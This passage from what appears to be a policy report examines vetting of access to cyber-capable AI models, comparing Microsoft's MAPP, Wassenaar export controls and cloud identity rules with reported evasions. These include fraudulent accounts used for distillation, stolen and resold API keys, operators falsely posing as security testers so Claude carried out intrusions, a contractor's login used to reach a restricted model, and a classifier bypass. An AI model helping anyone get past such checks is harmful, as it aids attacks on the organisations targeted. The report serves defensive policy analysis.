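Microsoft restricted access without a public finding of guilt. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reports that the limits apply to members in countries that require companies to report vulnerabilities to the government, including China. Those members now receive a general written description instead of working proof-of-concept code, according to Paganini's *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (2025). FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability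 Information* (2025) connects the decision to repeated Chinese use of flaws in Microsoft products.

The new limit depends on the law a member is subject to, because even an honest company may have to hand over what it knows. Anthropic can refuse applicants on similar grounds, and both policies disadvantage defenders who have done nothing wrong. For example, a Chinese antivirus company that receives only a written description will probably take longer to protect its customers.

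MAPP also shows how a small risk of each member leaking adds up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a programme has 100 members and each has a 1% chance of leaking in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year is 63%, and with 200 members it is 87%. A single leak from MAPP can give an attacker the flaw, and Microsoft can't take the information back. A developer whose model stays on its own servers can close the account that leaked, so the damage depends on how quickly the developer notices. But the lists of unpatched flaws that Glasswing's partners produce can leak in the same way as Microsoft's warnings.

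### Export controls on intrusion software

Governments have also tried to vet the buyers of hacking tools. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among 42 countries to control exports of weapons and dual-use technology. In 2013, according to The Hill, its members added to the list of controlled items the systems that command and deliver "intrusion software" and the technology for developing it. Exporters would need a government licence, and officials could consider who the customer was.

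Wassenaar's members wanted to restrict dangerous hacking tools, but their definition covered much more. Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* reports that Symantec, FireEye and other vendors thought it included their own products, because protective software also hooks into a system and modifies its code. The control on development technology would also have covered proof-of-concept exploits, so a researcher might have needed a licence to send one to a maintainer in another country as evidence of a flaw.

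The US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rule in 2015. Security companies warned that it would stifle cross-border research, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2015), and the department withdrew the proposal after receiving many critical comments.

In 2017 the Wassenaar members clarified that people don't need a licence to share material for vulnerability disclosure or incident response. Virus Bulletin's *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017) raised the concern that the old wording could also stop defenders from sharing the control tools of botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. Katie Moussouris, an expert on vulnerability disclosure, helped get the text changed. The US later introduced its own rule, and BIS's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) still had to cover exports of controlled technology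 for those two purposes.

The members started with a technical description, but no description of the code separated attack from defence, so they ended up exempting particular purposes. AI developers now face the same problem with requests for exploits. The exemptions have the same weakness as an applicant's description of the work, because the exporter states the purpose and nobody can watch what the recipient does with a file once it has crossed the border.

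It took four years to correct the wording. A similar mistake in a treaty on AI access could outlast several generations of models. Private programmes have an advantage over international ones because a developer can rewrite its own rules in a week, but a defender can lose access just as quickly.

The Wassenaar Arrangement is good evidence about the side effects of a vague rule but weak evidence about its benefits, because none of the evidence above measures whether the controls kept tools from abusive buyers. Counting refused licences wouldn't settle that either, since a refused buyer could have bought from a seller outside the arrangement.

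### Checks on cloud customers

The closest precedent for vetting users of a hosted model would be vetting customers of cloud computing companies. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. In October 2023, President Biden extended the plan to foreign resellers and to customers who train large AI models (Arnold & Porter, 2024). The department published its proposed rules in January 2024.

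*Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* (Slack, Duffy and colleagues) compares the department's proposal to the rules for banks. Cloud companies would have had to run a customer identification programme and report on it to the government. The proposal defined cloud services broadly enough to include proxy services and the systems that look up website addresses, which many customers use without renting a server.

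The department had not issued a final rule by January 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's order, which had instructed it to cover AI training. The older order on identity checks remained in force. The proposal is the earlier scheme that most resembles today's access programmes, but without a final rule it produced a good deal of legal analysis and no evidence of how many attackers such checks would stop.

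Even if the rule had been finished, it would have tested only part of what AI developers do. A cloud company can tell that a customer has rented 500 chips for a month but normally doesn't inspect what runs on them, while a model's developer can usually review the requests customers send.

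## Reported evasion of identity checks and access limits

When developers review customers' requests, they sometimes catch people who shouldn't have had access. In the published cases, people invented an identity, used another customer's account, lied about the purpose of their work, or got past the safeguards on a public model.

Most of the detailed cases come from Anthropic, which chose the ones to publish. Nearly all involve its ordinary models, not the restricted Mythos line. The cases show how hard people try to get access to a strong model, but they are only indirect evidence of how well the access tiers keep those people out.

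### False identities

The largest known frauds were attempts to copy Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with the model. The purpose was *distillation*, training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often distill their own models, but Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

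Anthropic noticed that many accounts were sending similar requests in a coordinated way. It says details attached to the requests pointed to particular companies and, in Moonshot's case, matched the public profiles of senior staff. None of the three companies had responded when TechInformed reported the accusation. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions.

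Each account produced fewer than 700 exchanges on average, so closing one hardly slowed a campaign. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic responded by tightening its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the types that fraudsters had used most. The stricter checks also apply to honest students and small firms.

The copying continued, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. That is more than nine times the February total for all three companies, although Anthropic may have become better at spotting such traffic. When Anthropic closed one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another.

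Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. This is modest evidence that a closed programme keeps out people who need millions of answers, though someone who needs only one exploit would be much harder to notice.

### Stolen and resold accounts

In spring 2026, a French-speaking activist used Claude to attack European political parties, news organisations and think tanks. The campaign lasted a month and relied entirely on API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. The activist targeted 42 organisations, broke into at least 14, and took data on party members and donors. An identity check on new customers would not have stopped the campaign, because the accounts belonged to real customers who had already signed up.

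Affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters also stole API keys from companies they had broken into. They used one of these keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Anthropic's newer rules for approved users make keys expire within seven days, which would have shortened this period considerably. But in one break-in, the group went from first access to bulk data theft within hours, so seven days is still long enough for an attack. The company whose key was stolen may also have to pay for the usage and explain why an attack came from its account.

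Criminals also want models that they can't buy. A Russian-speaking group that had previously robbed hotel-booking companies attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. It was trying to reach an unreleased version of Claude, and all of its attempts failed. Anthropic says other groups look for restricted models through its suppliers, outside evaluators and trusted access programmes. A small testing firm may therefore become a more attractive target once it is approved for access.

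Other people buy access from resellers. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre blamed resellers and open models for making the autumn's attacks cheaper. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the attackers' hacking software, like Cobalt Strike, was originally meant for authorised testers. The agency doesn't say how many attackers used resold accounts and how many used open models, so its description can't show how many attacks stricter checks might have prevented.

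Some resellers cheat their customers too. One group offered discounted access to Claude, secretly passed the requests to a different model, and stole the buyers' own Anthropic logins to sell to other resellers.

Closing a reseller's accounts may achieve little. In May 2026, Anthropic banned a platform that gave biologists access to Claude in countries where the company doesn't offer it, but the operator was back within days. Some of the platform's traffic went through a service that kept no data, which made its content harder to review. The cyber programmes could face the same problem, because some approved organisations are exempt from data retention. Anthropic can check these organisations when they apply, but it has much less evidence to examine if somebody later resells their access.

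### False purposes

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to break into organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The group succeeded in a handful of cases. Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

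The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Claude couldn't check this, and many of the individual tasks looked like ordinary security work. The sustained activity eventually exposed the group, but by then it had broken into some of its targets. Over the next ten days, Anthropic closed accounts as it identified them and warned the affected organisations. It also improved its classifiers and began building systems to detect such campaigns earlier.

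Verified access is a reasonable response to this kind of lie, because a reviewer who asked for a business registration and a client reference could have exposed a false employer. But a government might still pass these checks by setting up a real company or recruiting people with genuine credentials.

Anthropic found people with such credentials in a second espionage group, which targeted about 50 organisations. Two of its members were computing undergraduates at a Chinese university. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was applying for a job in offensive operations at another. One of the group's automated searches found more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in one month.

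One extortionist also claimed to have earned genuine bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies they had broken into and extorted. An applicant like this could show a reviewer real discoveries and payments, so a record of security work is only weak evidence of good intent, even though it is evidence of skill.

### Outside use of Mythos

The known case closest to a breach of a restricted access programme came at the launch of Project Glasswing in April 2026. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that members of a private online forum started using Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. They got in with the credentials of one member, who worked for a contractor that did evaluation work for Anthropic.

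The group had been using the model regularly for about two weeks when Bloomberg revealed the access. According to The Next Web, the group proved its access to Bloomberg with screenshots and a live demonstration. Fortune (2026) adds that the group hadn't used the model for cyberattacks but reportedly still had access at the time. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no sign that the activity went beyond the contractor's systems. The outcome of the investigation isn't publicly clear.

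This case came to light because the people involved showed a journalist what they were doing, which an intelligence service would not have done. PointGuard AI's *A Contractor’s Keys Unlocked Anthropic’s Restricted Mythos AI Preview* (2026) reports a warning from David Lindner, head of security at the software company Contrast Security, that hostile states almost certainly have Mythos already. He was guessing from the size of the programme, which at the time gave thousands of people at about 40 companies access to the model.

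Anthropic's September review of misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. This doesn't rule out misuse by approved users. During part of that period, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program relaxed the safeguards on Opus and Sonnet, and attackers used both model families. The case studies don't report whether any of the attackers' accounts were approved under the program.

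### The Fable 5 bypass

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, with classifiers to block most security work. Researchers at Amazon still got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw.

After the US government learned of the report, it imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June. eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide* says the order cited national security without giving details. The order barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

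Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass gave attackers very little. Weaker models found the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the exploit could produce the same demonstration, even Haiku 4.5, from its weakest class of models. This is the company's own account, and the order contained no detailed reasoning to compare it with. But Anthropic also says that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

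Removing security knowledge wouldn't have solved this problem easily. Anthropic would have had to make Fable 5 worse at these tasks than Haiku 4.5, which would have hurt ordinary programmers. Attackers could still have used one of the other models.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes the fix as a single filter aimed at the technique Amazon had reported. The filter blocks that technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

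Anthropic made several commitments to the government as well. It promised earlier access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also started drafting a common severity scale for bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has four criteria:

- how much the bypass adds to what existing tools can do
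- how many kinds of attack it makes possible
- how little effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily other people can find it

If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon finding would score very low on the first criterion. A scale that both sides had accepted in advance might have let the government wait a few days for a fix. But a scale that a developer and its partners wrote alone might not have persuaded officials who had no time to check the result.

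The interruption affected legitimate users much more than it is known to have affected attackers. Approved defenders lost access to Mythos 5, even though the Amazon report was about Fable 5. Some US organisations regained access after the government approved them on 26 June, but on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones. An 18-day interruption uses up about 9% of a 28-week lead over open-weight models.

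Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide to the order, advises companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. With such controls, a developer could obey a similar order without cutting off Americans. Foreign defenders would still lose access, and all users would also have to tell the developer their nationality.

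### Countermeasures and the vetted insider

The developers have some answer to each of these failures, but each answer leaves a gap.

| What went wrong | Main countermeasure | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| The customer invented an identity | Photo ID, business registries, and searches for linked accounts | A real person or company can apply on the attacker's behalf |
| Somebody stole a login or key | Security keys, short-lived API keys and registered network addresses | An intruder can do damage before the key expires |
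| A customer resold access | Searches for unusual traffic, and repeat identity checks | The reseller can open new accounts, and traffic without data retention is hard to review |
| The customer lied about the purpose | Proof of past work, narrower tiers and review of stored requests | A skilled attacker can have a genuine record |
| The public safeguards failed | Better classifiers, and rewards or reporting channels for people who find bypasses | Someone may find a new bypass, and stricter filters block more honest work |
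| An approved employee misused access | Background checks, limits on users and review of stored requests | The misuse can look exactly like the person's job |

The last and hardest problem is misuse by approved users. A tester who decides to attack a former client has a genuine identity, a secure account and a good professional record. The tester's access tier permits the requests because breaking into systems is the tester's job, and a reviewer usually can't see which targets the employer has permission to attack.

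As with leaks from Microsoft's early-warning programme, small individual risks add up. Suppose each user has a one in 10,000 chance of misusing access in a given year (an invented figure). Anthropic's limit of 75 users for Red Team Access would keep the chance of at least one case below 1% at any one organisation, but across 100 organisations with 75 users each, the chance would be 53%.

An employer could reduce the risk by requiring a second person to approve each live target before the model runs an exploit against it. That would stop one dishonest employee acting alone, but it would slow urgent work and wouldn't help if the whole firm were dishonest. Proof of permission from the target's owner would be better where practical. Anthropic's September review doesn't describe an approved defender turning attacker, so there is no field evidence about which of these controls would work.

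### Why the cases don't give a rate

None of these reports provides a measured figure to replace the screening example's assumption that vetting stops 90% of attackers. To calculate that share, a developer would need to know how many attackers sought access and how many got it, including those it never noticed. Anthropic found the 2025 espionage group because the activity was intense and sustained. A more patient group might have escaped detection, and the detected cases don't show how many such groups there were.

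More reports don't necessarily mean more evasion. A developer that hires more investigators will find more misuse even if the true amount stays the same, and one that keeps no data may report none.

The number of fraudulent accounts is also a poor measure of the number of attackers. Three companies were allegedly behind 24,000 accounts, while the activist who got into 14 organisations was one person using other people's keys.

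### Going around the gate

Some attackers never face a check because they use open-weight models. Even perfect vetting by Anthropic and OpenAI would affect them only by keeping more capable models out of their reach until open models caught up.

The distillation cases suggest that safeguards can affect that delay. According to Anthropic, Z.ai tried to collect Fable's answers on cybersecurity tasks before releasing GLM-5.3. The attempt failed because of Fable's safeguards, so Z.ai's staff switched to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and another leading American developer's top model, which they considered less well safeguarded. This supports The Decoder's suggestion that safeguards help explain why open models trail by longer in cybersecurity than in general ability, though the evidence is Anthropic's account of its own safeguards.

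It also shows the limits of what one developer can do. Strict safeguards on Fable didn't prevent Z.ai's GLM-5.3 from exploiting Firefox in Ament and colleagues' test, though nobody outside Z.ai knows how much of that skill came from Fable.
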